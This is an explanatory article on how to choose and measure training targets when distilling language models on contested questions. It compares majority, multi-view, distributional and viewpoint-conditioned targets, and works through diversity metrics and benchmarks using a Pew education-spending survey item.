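# Diversity and consensus in training targets for distilling language models on contested questions

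## What does a model learn from when it is trained on a contested question?

Distillation trains one language model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. A language model continues text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. The student is often smaller and cheaper to run, and developers use distillation because much of the teacher's skill carries over.

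When a question has a right answer, the student model should learn to give it, but it is not obvious what the student should learn when the question is contested, such as whether the government should spend more on schools. It could learn the most common opinion, a summary of the debate, or a spread of opinions like the public's. Whoever builds the training data makes that choice, knowingly or not, by setting the training target, which is the answer or distribution over answers that training rewards the student for reproducing.

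### One written answer, or the odds on all of them

*In Good GRACEs* (2025), a paper on choosing teachers, describes the common procedure roughly as follows: the teacher writes M responses to each of N prompts (the texts a model has to respond to), and the student is fine-tuned on the resulting N × M texts. Fine-tuning means further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of general text. The teacher samples its responses, drawing each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The student is trained only on the finished texts, and this training raises the probability it gives to each token in them.

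A student model can also learn by copying the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a prompt offers four options, A to D, and the teacher gives A 90 percent, B 8 percent, C 1.5 percent and D 0.5 percent. A single sampled answer will most likely be A, and a student trained on that answer learns nothing about B, whereas training on the probabilities gives it all four figures. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) calls training on sampled answers hard distillation and training on probabilities soft distillation. It notes that soft distillation needs the raw scores behind the teacher's probabilities, which many commercial models do not expose. Most recent distillation of language models therefore uses text written by the teacher, according to *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026).

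Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They trained small networks on a large network's probabilities because even the probabilities of wrong answers carry information. For example, a picture of a BMW is more likely to be mistaken for a garbage truck than for a carrot. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) applied the idea to machine translation and found that a student could learn well from one complete translation per sentence, even though the teacher gave that translation an average probability of only 1.3 to 2.3 percent, depending on the language pair.

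Neither result transfers straightforwardly to opinions. In image recognition, the second-most-likely answer is a mistake, though an informative one. In translation, the 98 percent that the single text leaves out is presumably largely other acceptable wordings, and omitting those does little harm. But on a question about school spending, the second-most-likely answer may be what a third of the country thinks.

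Soft distillation conveys more of the teacher's spread of positions than a single written answer does, but in free text, how much more depends on which texts the student trains on. On a multiple-choice question, the teacher's next-token probabilities are the probabilities of the positions. In an essay, once the teacher's text has begun "Yes, because", the later probabilities concern how to argue for yes. A student that copies the probabilities along that one text gets information about the alternative only at the opening word, and does not learn how the teacher would have argued for no.

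### What makes a question contested

A contested question is one on which informed people disagree and no agreed method settles the answer. Each half of that definition excludes something.

The second half of the definition above excludes factual questions with a known answer. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), whose vocabulary most of this field has adopted, distinguishes correct answers from reasonable ones. A correct answer is one that somebody can conclusively verify, or that the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would accept. A reasonable answer has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or the agreement of "significant swaths of the population". Because either test is enough, a falsehood that a third of the public believes would count as reasonable unless someone applies one of the extra restrictions that Sorensen and colleagues allow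 for. The word "informed" in the definition reduces this problem but does not remove it, because people also disagree about who is informed.

In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) distinguish ambiguous input, which lacks information, from what they call polyphonic input, which is clear but open to several valid perspectives. In their examples from hate-speech detection, a post containing a reclaimed slur is ambiguous until the reader knows who wrote it, while "I hate boomers" is clear, but people disagree about whether boomers can be a target of hate speech. The two kinds of input call for different training targets, because a clarifying question helps only with the ambiguous kind. A question can also be both. "Should we spend more on education?" doesn't specify who "we" are, and people would still disagree if it did.

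*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of questions without consensus, sorted into seven categories by the source of the disagreement. One category is personal taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. People who disagree about that need not think each other mistaken or live with each other's choices, whereas people who disagree about the federal budget usually do think each other mistaken, and they all get the same budget. Another category is unsolved science, such as whether parallel universes exist, where knowledge is missing and values need not conflict. Moral dilemmas and social or political controversies come closest to contested questions in the strict sense, but even they fit loosely. For example, the controversies include whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures. Websites certainly conflict on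 this, but historians and geneticists have methods that bear on it.

Whether a question is contested also depends on where it is asked. *Think Again!* (2025), a study of the opinions that language models express, gives the example of gun control, which is bitterly disputed in the United States but much less so in Europe. Anyone who marks questions as contested in a training set is therefore using some population as a reference.

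### One survey question, four targets

One survey question illustrates the choice of training target. In December 2018, the Pew Research Center asked 2,524 US adults what priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education if it wanted to improve life for future generations. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reports that 53.8 percent called it a top priority, 34.0 percent called it important but not a top priority, 8.2 percent called it a lower priority, and 3.9 percent said it should not be done.

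Jo took the figures from OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built from Pew's polls in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). Each respondent picks one option, and the dataset adds up the picks, weighting each person to correct for groups the sample over- or under-represents. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 41 December 2018 Final Topline* (2019) lists slightly different shares for the same item, 54, 33, 8 and 5 percent, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. A target taken from the public is therefore an estimate, and the decimals in Jo's version are more precise than the survey can support.

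The Pew item is contested in the sense that ranking one public good above others is a value judgement that no method settles. Whether its answer shares also make it contested depends on how one groups the options. For the datasets with human answer counts, Radharapu and colleagues generally kept a two-answer question only if no answer drew more than 70 percent. The Pew item meets that threshold with four options, since its most common answer has 53.8 percent, but fails if one merges the top two into "at least important", which has 87.8 percent.

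Now suppose a developer wants to train a student on this question. There are at least four things the student could learn from.

If a model is trained on the majority answer alone, every training example has the answer "a top priority". This leaves out the other three answers, which 46 people in 100 gave. The majority answer is one kind of consensus target, a single answer that represents a whole group.

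**One multi-view answer.** Every training example is a short text saying, for example, that many Americans would make more federal money for education their top priority, others think it important but would put something else first, a smaller group ranks it low, and a few oppose it. A useful answer would also give the reasons for each view. The Pew item records only positions, so the reasons have to come from another source, which in distillation is the teacher.

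A developer can train a model on many single-view answers in the same proportions as the public's views. Out of 1,000 training examples, 538 would be "top priority", 340 "important", 82 "lower priority" and 39 "should not be done", with one lost to rounding. A small training set can leave out the rarest view entirely. If a developer draws ten answers at those odds, the chance that none of them is "should not be done" is 0.961 to the tenth power, or about two in three. With a hundred draws, it falls to about 2 percent.

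A training example can name a viewpoint in the prompt and give only that view in the answer. On a question about education spending, for instance, the student model learns to answer that the spending should not be done when the prompt asks for the view of someone who wants the federal government out of schooling. It learns to answer that the spending is a top priority when the prompt asks for the view of someone who puts schools before everything else.

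The difference between the first target and the third shows up in the arithmetic of training. Jo trained a small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, directly on the public's shares, with no teacher involved. For each question the quantity to minimise was the cross-entropy

−Σ P(v) log Q(v),

where v runs over the options, P(v) is the public's share for an option and Q(v) is the probability the model gives it. This sum is smallest when Q equals P, so the training pushes the model towards 53.8, 34.0, 8.2 and 3.9 percent. For the majority target, P becomes 1 for "top priority" and 0 for everything else. The sum shrinks to −log Q(top priority), which is smallest when the model gives that answer with certainty. Any probability left on the other answers then counts as error. The formula is the same in both cases, and only the target has changed.

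### Three kinds of pluralism

The last three targets correspond to three properties that Sorensen and colleagues define for a model that is to represent diverse values and perspectives.

The property behind the multi-view answer is called *Overton pluralism*, after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its output contains all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a list or synthesised into one response. The number of people who hold a view matters only in deciding whether to include it. It is unclear whether the 3.9 percent who oppose the spending are a significant enough part of the population for their view to be included. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a minimum threshold of support as one way to decide, but don't specify the number. They also recognise the danger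 of false balance, where a fringe view gets as much space as a common one. Stating the level of support for each view would help, though they note that language models were poor at this when they wrote.

The third target, with its many single-view answers, aims at *distributional pluralism*, which means that the model is as likely to give any particular answer as a given population is. The Pew shares describe the distribution of answers among US adults in December 2018. A model that matches a population will often express a harmful opinion if that opinion is common. Developers must also choose the population, and it is unclear which one suits a general-purpose assistant with users everywhere. Santurkar and colleagues had already warned that an exact match with the US public may not be desirable, and they offered their dataset as a way to probe model behaviour, not as something to optimise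 indiscriminately.

*Steerable pluralism* corresponds to training on a separate answer for each named viewpoint. It requires a model, given a question and an attribute such as a value, a school of thought or a group, to produce a response that faithfully reflects the attribute. A position such as "someone who wants Washington out of schooling" more or less determines the answer, but a group label such as "a Republican" does not. According to Pew Research Center's *Worries, priorities and potential problem-solvers* (2019), 66 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans called more education spending a top priority. A training set in which every Democrat says "top priority" and no Republican does would misstate the views of about a third of each party. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which they call stereotyping or "flattening". One remedy is to combine steerable and distributional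 pluralism by training on a distribution of answers for each group.

Success on one of these properties does not guarantee success on the others. In a population with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and the Pew percentages, 51 percent overall say "top priority". A student that gives that answer 36 percent of the time when speaking as a Democrat and 66 percent as a Republican has the parties backwards, but its overall rate is still 51 percent. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, make the same point with an invented example and conclude that a claim of pluralism has to specify whose views it measures against and what the model should do with them. They also sorted 29 papers by the kind of pluralism each one tested and the people it tested against, which produced 38 entries because some papers tested more than one combination. Only four of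 the 38 concern Overton pluralism, so the multi-view answer has the least research behind it, though it is probably the most familiar of these targets to anyone who has asked a chatbot about politics.

### What "diverse" means for each target

| Target | Kind of pluralism | Views inside one answer | Change from one answer to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | None | One | None |
| Multi-view answer | Overton | All reasonable ones | None needed |
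| Single-view answers in proportion | Distributional | One | In line with the population's shares |
| Answer for each named viewpoint | Steerable | One | When the prompt names another viewpoint |

A model can therefore cover every view in each answer and give much the same answer every time, or it can give only one side in each answer but vary widely in which side it gives. This happens in practice. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared two versions of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. The base version had learned only to continue text, while the Chat version was trained further to be a helpful assistant. They put 434 short controversial questions to both, drew five answers to each question, and had GPT-4 sort the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other".

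The base model mostly answered yes or no, and it often changed sides from one draw to the next. The Chat model mostly answered "both", and did so consistently. Its five answers to a question also shared more vocabulary, with an average overlap of 0.36 against 0.17 for the base model, on a scale from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (identical vocabulary). They were about eleven times as long. The assistant training therefore appears to have destroyed diversity between answers but increased it within each answer. Lake and colleagues lean towards the second reading. On a separate set of open-ended questions, they found that what the base model mentioned and the Chat model left out was mostly of low quality.

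That defence works for a reader who wants to know what the positions are, but not for one who wants to know how common they are, because a model that always answers "both" gives the same reply whether opinion is evenly split or lopsided. The experiment is also limited because the models are small and old, the questions invite a yes or a no, and some questions are contested only in a very loose sense, such as one about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark.

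Lake and colleagues did not train a student on these answers. If they had, five samples per question from the Chat model would mostly have been five versions of the same two-sided answer. Five from the base model would have been a mixture of one-sided answers, many of them poor. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of the base model's answers at 2.2 out of 5 on average, against 4.8 for the Chat model's. A developer who picks the Chat model as teacher because it writes better has also picked the multi-view target, perhaps without noticing. Drawing more samples would not change that, because fifty answers can differ in every sentence and still take the same position on school spending.

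## How is the diversity of perspectives measured?

A developer who has picked a training target needs to check whether the teacher's answers meet it, and then whether the student's do. Some measures compare how often a model gives each answer with how often people give it. Others check a written answer against a list of views it ought to contain. A third group measures only how much a model's answers differ from one another. Most published scores are for finished chat models, not distilled students, but the measures require only a model's text or probabilities, so a developer can also apply them to a student or a training set.

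### Comparing shares of answers

Entropy is the simplest summary of how widely answers are spread. For a distribution P over options v, it is

H(P) = −Σ P(v) ln P(v).

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Its exponential is the effective number of answers, which is how many equally common answers would have the same entropy. On the Pew education question, 53.8 percent of the public answered "top priority", 34.0 percent "important", 8.2 percent "lower priority" and 3.9 percent "should not be done". These shares have an entropy of about 1.03 nats, or 2.8 effective answers. A model that always gives the majority answer has zero entropy and one effective answer, and a model that gives all four answers equally often has 1.39 nats and four effective answers.

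Entropy does not depend on which answer has which share. A model with the public's shares in reverse order, with 53.8 percent of its answers being "should not be done", also has 2.8 effective answers. Random noise also raises entropy. *Modular Pluralism* (2024), which combines a main model with smaller models trained on particular communities' texts, considers whether its method could have improved results simply by adding noise. It reports that on models without assistant training, the method left entropy at about the level of the baselines, which suggests that noise did not produce the gains there.

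Measuring representativeness requires a comparison with people. Total variation distance adds up the gaps between the two sets of shares and halves the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|.

The distance between a model and the public is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the public's distribution of answers. For the model that always gives the majority answer, this is 0.46, or 46 of every 100 answers. For the model that gives all four answers equally often, it is 0.38, so that model represents the public better on this measure.

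Total variation treats every change alike. Moving an answer from "top priority" to "important" counts as much as moving it to "should not be done". Wasserstein distance also counts how far each answer has to move, which makes sense when the options have an order. For options at positions 1 to 4, as Jo lists them for this question, the formula is

W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|,

where F_P(k) is the share of answers at position k or lower. The always-majority model is now 0.62 steps from the public and the equal-shares model 0.88 steps, so the ranking has flipped.

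| Model's answers | Effective answers | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance | Wasserstein (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shares as the public | 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "top priority" | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| All four equally | 4.0 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Public's shares reversed | 2.8 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.76 |

The flip occurs because the equal-shares model gives half its answers to the two options at the far end of the scale, "lower priority" and "should not be done", which only 12 percent of the public chose. Its average position is 2.5, against 1.62 for the public and 1 for the always-majority model. The most diverse model in the table is therefore not the most representative, and on one reasonable measure it is less representative than a model with no diversity.

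The choice of distance depends on whether the answer options are ordered. Jo used Wasserstein distance for survey questions with ordered answers and total variation for questions from the game show *Family Feud*, where answers such as "magazines", "newspapers" and "road signs" have no order. Even for ordered answers, Wasserstein distance assumes that the step from "top priority" to "important" is equal to the step from "lower priority" to "should not be done", though many respondents would probably see the second as larger.

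Jensen-Shannon distance needs no ordering. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v)/Q(v)], which becomes infinite as soon as a model gives zero probability to an answer that some people gave. The always-majority model is infinitely far from the public by that measure. To avoid this, the Jensen-Shannon version compares each distribution with their midpoint M = ½(P + Q):

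JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

The distance is the square root of this divergence. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), which compared models' probabilities with labels from 100 people per example, preferred it to KL because it is symmetric and stays between 0 and 1. Researchers differ on whether to take the square root and which logarithm to use, so published figures are easy to misread. For example, the always-majority model scores 0.53 as a distance with base-2 logarithms, as in the table, but 0.20 as a divergence with natural logarithms.

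All three distances can be small even when a model has dropped a minority view entirely. Suppose one model matches the public except that it never says "should not be done" and says "lower priority" 3.9 percentage points too often. Another gives all four answers but says "top priority" 3.9 points less often than the public and "important" 3.9 points more often. Both models are 0.04 from the public in total variation and 0.04 steps away in Wasserstein distance. For this reason, Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting missing answers separately. Small differences between models may also be noise. The shares in Jo's version of the Pew item differ from those in Pew's published table by 0.01 in total variation.

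### The survey datasets

OpinionQA, the source of the education question, supplies the human shares for many of these comparisons. Jo describes it as 1,506 questions, each with at most five options placed on a scale. Santurkar and colleagues used it to compare models with 60 US demographic groups and found a mismatch about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, which makes the distance easier to interpret.

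GlobalOpinionQA, introduced by Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extends the approach to other countries with 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, the paper compares the model's probability for every option with the share of each country's respondents who chose it. The similarity between a model and a country is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between these two distributions, averaged over questions. This distance doesn't require ordered options, which suits the dataset because many questions offer "Don't know" or "Depends on the situation", answers with no natural place on a scale.

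One survey question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model, an Anthropic assistant, gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of respondents in the United States, 49 percent in Turkey and 83 percent in Russia chose it. The model's answer was far more one-sided than the responses in any of these countries.

An average over many questions can also hide caricatured answers to some of them. When Durmus and colleagues asked the model to answer as someone from a named country, its answers became more similar overall to that country's. Yet when asked as a Russian whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model assigned 73.9 percent to "morally unacceptable" and 0.5 percent to "morally acceptable". The shares among actual Russians were about 31 and 42 percent. The researchers also acknowledge that a national average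 leaves out variation within a country.

Scores on the same dataset are not always comparable. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) tested a model on GlobalOpinionQA in two ways, once on 331 two-option and 638 four-point questions and once on 560 Pew questions in 15 countries. It warns against comparing its figures from the first test with those of other studies, because those studies chose questions and constructed the model's answers differently. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish a model's first-token probabilities, its sampled answers and the percentages it states when asked. Soft distillation copies the first-token probabilities, while hard distillation copies the sampled answers.

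Free text makes even a simple comparison of shares difficult, because someone has to decide which answers are the same. In his *Family Feud* experiment, Jo first calculated the model's probability for each answer on the human list and ignored everything else. An untrained model gave almost no probability to any listed answer, yet its total variation distance was about 0.5, although a model whose answers had nothing in common with people's should score 1. Jo then drew 100 answers per question and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "umbrella" and "parasol". With the groups' probabilities scaled to add up to 1, the untrained model scored exactly 1 on about 30 percent of the questions. Longer answers, such as essays on school funding, are harder to group by meaning.

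### Checking an answer against a list of views

For longer answers, most researchers give up on exact shares and ask which views appear. Wu and Bodhwani define two quantities. If O_H is the set of views that people hold and O_M the set in the model's answer, then

coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H| and validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|.

If the four Pew answers are the reference list, a text that presents "top priority", "important" and a third view that nobody in the survey expressed has a coverage of 2/4 and a validity of 2/3. Coverage alone would favour a model that lists every view it can generate. Both figures depend on where the list comes from and who decides whether a view is present.

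#### DebateQA

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DebateQA*, built their lists of perspectives from web pages. They collected 2,941 debatable questions, retrieved three to five documents for each from domains they considered trustworthy, such as .edu and .gov, and had GPT-4 extract the distinct points of view. GPT-4 then expanded each point into a longer "partial answer". Three human annotators checked the results, and the researchers removed 767 partial answers that at least two had found substandard.

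Their Perspective Diversity score measures how easily a small language model can reproduce the partial answers after reading the answer under test. The small model receives that answer, A, with a request to restate it, and the score adds up the perplexity of each partial answer PA_i:

P.D. = Σ_i PPL(PA_i | A), with PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ_j log P(y_j | A, y_<j)).

Here y_j is the j-th of the N tokens in the partial answer. Perplexity works like the effective number of answers, so a perplexity of 10 means that the small model is as uncertain about each next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. If A already contains the content of a partial answer, the tokens become easier to predict and the perplexity falls, so a lower Perspective Diversity score is better, despite its name. Because the score is a sum, questions with more partial answers tend to have higher scores, so it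 is suitable for comparing models on the same questions but not for comparing questions.

Xu and colleagues tested the score on 500 answers from five models. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.825 with human preferences (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.706 for a method in which GPT-4o graded the answers directly. The first version of the paper, *DebateQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), reports correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 between human annotators, so the score matches human preferences almost as closely as one annotator matches another.

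The reference lists are a weaker part of the measure because they can include the same argument twice. On whether birth order influences personality, for example, one partial answer is that birth order has no lasting effect on the "Big Five" personality traits. Another is that it has no effect on four of those traits: extraversion, emotional stability, agreeableness and conscientiousness. An answer that makes this argument once gets credit for it twice. Shared vocabulary presumably also affects perplexity, so an answer that describes a view only to dismiss it could still improve the score.

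For the second DebateQA measure, Dispute Awareness, a language model judges, yes or no, whether an answer acknowledges that the question is debatable. Its judgements matched human labels 80 percent of the time. An answer can pass with a single sentence saying that people disagree, followed by one side's case, so the measure does not measure coverage of perspectives.

#### Entailment

*Modular Pluralism* compares an answer with the entries in Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of values, rights and duties that bear on particular situations. The score is the percentage of entries that the answer implies, as determined by an entailment model, a classifier trained to detect whether one text implies another.

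This takes little compute, but the result depends heavily on the classifier. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses coverage as a training reward, repeated its evaluation with two other entailment models. On the same part of the test, an earlier method scored 31.4 with one model and 60.3 with the other. Such scores can help rank methods evaluated with the same classifier and threshold, but they shouldn't be read as the fraction of relevant views an answer contains.

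#### OvertonBench

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) relied on people both to supply the list of perspectives and to judge how well answers represented them. They recruited 1,208 US participants, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each three of 60 questions. For each question, participants wrote a short statement of their view, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

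A clustering algorithm grouped people who voted alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint. A model covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4 ("mostly represented"). Its coverage on a question is the fraction of viewpoints it covers, and its OvertonScore is its average coverage across questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues chose votes over embeddings or entailment so that the participants, not a language model, would determine which statements belong together.

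The eight models averaged 0.39, and most had similar scores. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raises the score only to 0.69.

This score gives a rare viewpoint the same weight as a common one, so the benchmark also has a version that weights each viewpoint by the size of its group. The two scores can differ widely. On an item labelled "Russia Ally", Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick each covered four of eight viewpoints, but Claude's four represented 7 percent of participants and Llama's represented 86 percent. A hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would get a weighted score of 0.52, and seven of the eight real models scored lower. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups may be noisier, which would make it harder for a model to reach the threshold.

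The groups are often tiny. Each question had about 60 participants, and the algorithm divided them into as many as 17 groups. On the item about diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one of four viewpoints, and that viewpoint had a weight of 0.017, or about one person in 60. The unweighted score counts it as a quarter of the total, though it is debatable whether one participant's votes make a viewpoint.

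Repeating such a study for every new model, or for every version of a student during training, would be expensive. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict each participant's ratings on 15 political questions. Its predictions of single ratings correlated with the real ones at 0.66, compared with 0.64 for the average of the participant's ratings of the other seven models. The method still requires people, because the judge takes each participant's written view and some of their ratings as input.

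The paper reports a much higher correlation of 0.88 for the ranking of models. But that test replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each ranking still came from people. When all eight models are ranked by the predicted scores listed in the paper, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Most of the drop is due to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which moves from seventh place to first. Without it, the correlation is 0.68. None of these correlations is very reliable, because most of the human scores are too close to separate statistically, but 0.88 is too optimistic for a developer who wants to use the judge alone.

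Coverage is also different from neutrality, which developers' political bias tests measure. Across seven models, human raters tended to see those with higher coverage as more politically slanted (the correlation between neutrality and coverage was −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off, but a bland answer could plausibly avoid offending anyone while representing very few people's views.

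#### Judging whether two arguments express the same view

Any coverage score depends on recognising the same view in different wording. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this. They started with 762 short arguments for and against 100 claims on Kialo, a debate website. For each argument, they found five related Reddit comments, and GPT-4o used each comment to write a longer version of the argument in the style of an online discussion. This produced 3,810 texts, each with a known source argument. Human checkers rated a sample of 100 texts for faithfulness to the original argument, giving an average of 4.92 out of 5.

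In one task, a model reads a paragraph assembled from several of these texts and counts the distinct opinions. The best model, QwQ-32B, got the exact number in 36.2 percent of cases, compared with 44.0 percent for people. The models typically counted too many. On the 47 paragraphs that all twelve models got wrong, 71.5 percent of their answers were too high. In one case, four of eight passages made the same point, that schools harm pupils' mental health by enforcing conformity, and models tended to count different phrasings as different opinions. A developer who asks such a model to count the views in a training set would probably overestimate the variety.

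People's low score suggests that the number of opinions in a text is poorly defined. On trophy hunting, Kialo lists "helps conservation efforts" and "benefits local communities" as separate arguments, and a passage about hunting fees that pay for both could belong to either. When Nie and colleagues asked people and models to identify the source argument instead of counting opinions, people were right 90.6 percent of the time and the best model 85.4 percent. Models are thus better at matching text to a given list than at working out the list themselves, which favours measures that have a reference list. Stronger models are now available and may do better.

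Measured diversity also depends on how broad the items on the list are. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared generated book reviews with human ones, both on the topics they mention and on the broader perspectives behind those topics. In its best configuration, Gemini 2.5 covered 98 percent of the human topics, but coverage of perspectives was considerably lower for every model. Book reviews are matters of taste, but the same gap could easily appear in answers about education spending, which might mention taxes, teachers and test scores without combining them into any position that people hold.

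### Measuring variety without a reference

When no list or survey exists, researchers often measure how much a model's answers differ from one another. The oldest method counts words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the distinct-n score is

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams.

Distinct-2, the number of different two-word runs divided by the total number, can score two sentences that agree as more diverse than two that disagree. "Education should be a top priority" and "Education should not be a top priority" contradict each other, but only 7 of their 11 two-word runs are different, so they score 0.64. "Schools deserve more federal money than anything else" and "Put education first in the budget" both support prioritizing education, but they have no two-word run in common, so they score 1.0.

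A model's answers can vary in wording but take the same position, because most of the tokens it samples affect only the phrasing. The position often depends on a few tokens, such as a "not" or an opening "Yes", and if the model nearly always makes the same choice at those points, nearly all its answers take the same side.

Embeddings are meant to get past the wording. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

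cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

and the diversity of a set of answers is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs. Related meaning is not the same as agreement, however. Arguments for and against school spending share a topic and most of their vocabulary, and they can end up close together.

Two of the studies above happen to show how loose the connection is. Nie and colleagues used embeddings to find the Reddit comment closest to each Kialo argument, but human checkers rated the comments' relevance to the topic at only 3.31 out of 5, with some at 0. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried to predict participants' ratings of how well an answer represented them, using their rating of the other answer closest to it in embedding space. These predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the real ratings, lower than the 0.64 obtained from each participant's average rating.

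Clustering sorts the answers into groups, so that one can calculate entropy over the groups. If the groups correspond to positions, this comes closest to measuring diversity of perspectives without a reference. Lake and colleagues used a simple version with four groups. But when an algorithm forms the groups, their number depends on how similar two answers must be to count as the same, and researchers disagree about where to set that threshold for embeddings. A student model trained on fifty paraphrases of one opinion could have one effective answer at one threshold and a dozen at another.

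*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares a model's outputs with individual human responses, including several that express similar content, so no one has to define categories of views in advance. The method was designed for details such as the events and relationships in a story, and it is unclear how well it would separate political positions.

### What a good score can leave out

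An answer can include a view in a form that its holders would reject. For example, a lenient judge might count "Some people oppose education spending because they don't value schools" as covering the opponents' view. Among the measures here, only OvertonBench uses ratings from people who hold the views. These ratings show whether people feel represented but not why, so a high rating could mean that the answer states their view fairly or simply that it sides with them. Developers can also turn such ratings into a consensus target by looking for an answer that opposing sides approve of equally.

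The strength of a view is even harder to measure. A yes-or-no coverage score treats two sides as equal even if an answer gives one side three developed arguments and the other a single weak sentence. Automated judges also have trouble with views that a text concedes and then rebuts. In another PERSPECTRA task, models had to decide which side a mixed paragraph favoured. Of the 34 paragraphs that every model got wrong, 20 began by granting a point to one side before arguing for the other. Surveys capture strength only when their answer options distinguish it. The Pew item separates "top priority" from "important", but it does not record how firmly respondents hold either opinion or what would change their minds.

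Diversity scores also depend on the prompt. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* splits real online discussions into separate claims, which serve as its reference list, and finds that models cover fewer of these claims once the user reveals a belief. A teacher that covers many views when asked neutrally may therefore produce a narrower training set if the prompts come from real users who state their beliefs.

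Finally, no score can count a view that is missing from the reference list. DebateQA's lists contain 90.4 percent of the perspectives in the documents retrieved for it, but they cannot include a view that has no page on a trusted domain. OvertonBench's lists come from English-speaking US residents who take online surveys. The Pew item has the same limitation on a smaller scale. Someone who wants the states, not the federal government, to spend more on schools would probably have to choose "should not be done", along with people who want less spent on schools altogether. A student model could match all four shares exactly without expressing that person's view.

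## How narrow are one teacher's default answers?

A teacher's default answers are the ones it gives when the prompt specifies no viewpoint and includes no instruction to vary the answers. Sampling several default answers to the same prompt gives the student a range of views with little extra work if they vary as much as people's answers do, but if they are nearly all the same, fifty samples teach the student little more than one would.

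### Creative and everyday requests

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and drew 50 answers to each from every model they tested. They embedded the answers and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers that one model gave to one request. This average was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

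Making the sampling more random helped only a little. With a setting that flattens the token probabilities and then drops the least likely tokens, 61 percent of the pairs from the same model were still above 0.8.

It is hard to tell from these figures how many different ideas the answers contained. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, which may explain part of the gap between their similarity of 0.8 and the 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues call the lower range a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline.

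For a better comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used answers from 43 of the original models to measure the similarity between answers that gave different ideas for the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. A clustering algorithm separated the ideas for 50 requests, and a language model did so from the text alone for 15. With the clustering algorithm, the median similarity was 0.72 and 32 percent of the pairs were above 0.8. With the language model, the median was 0.70 and 20 percent were above 0.8. A similarity of 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two answers contain the same idea. Still, the original same-model pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs, so part of the effect remains.

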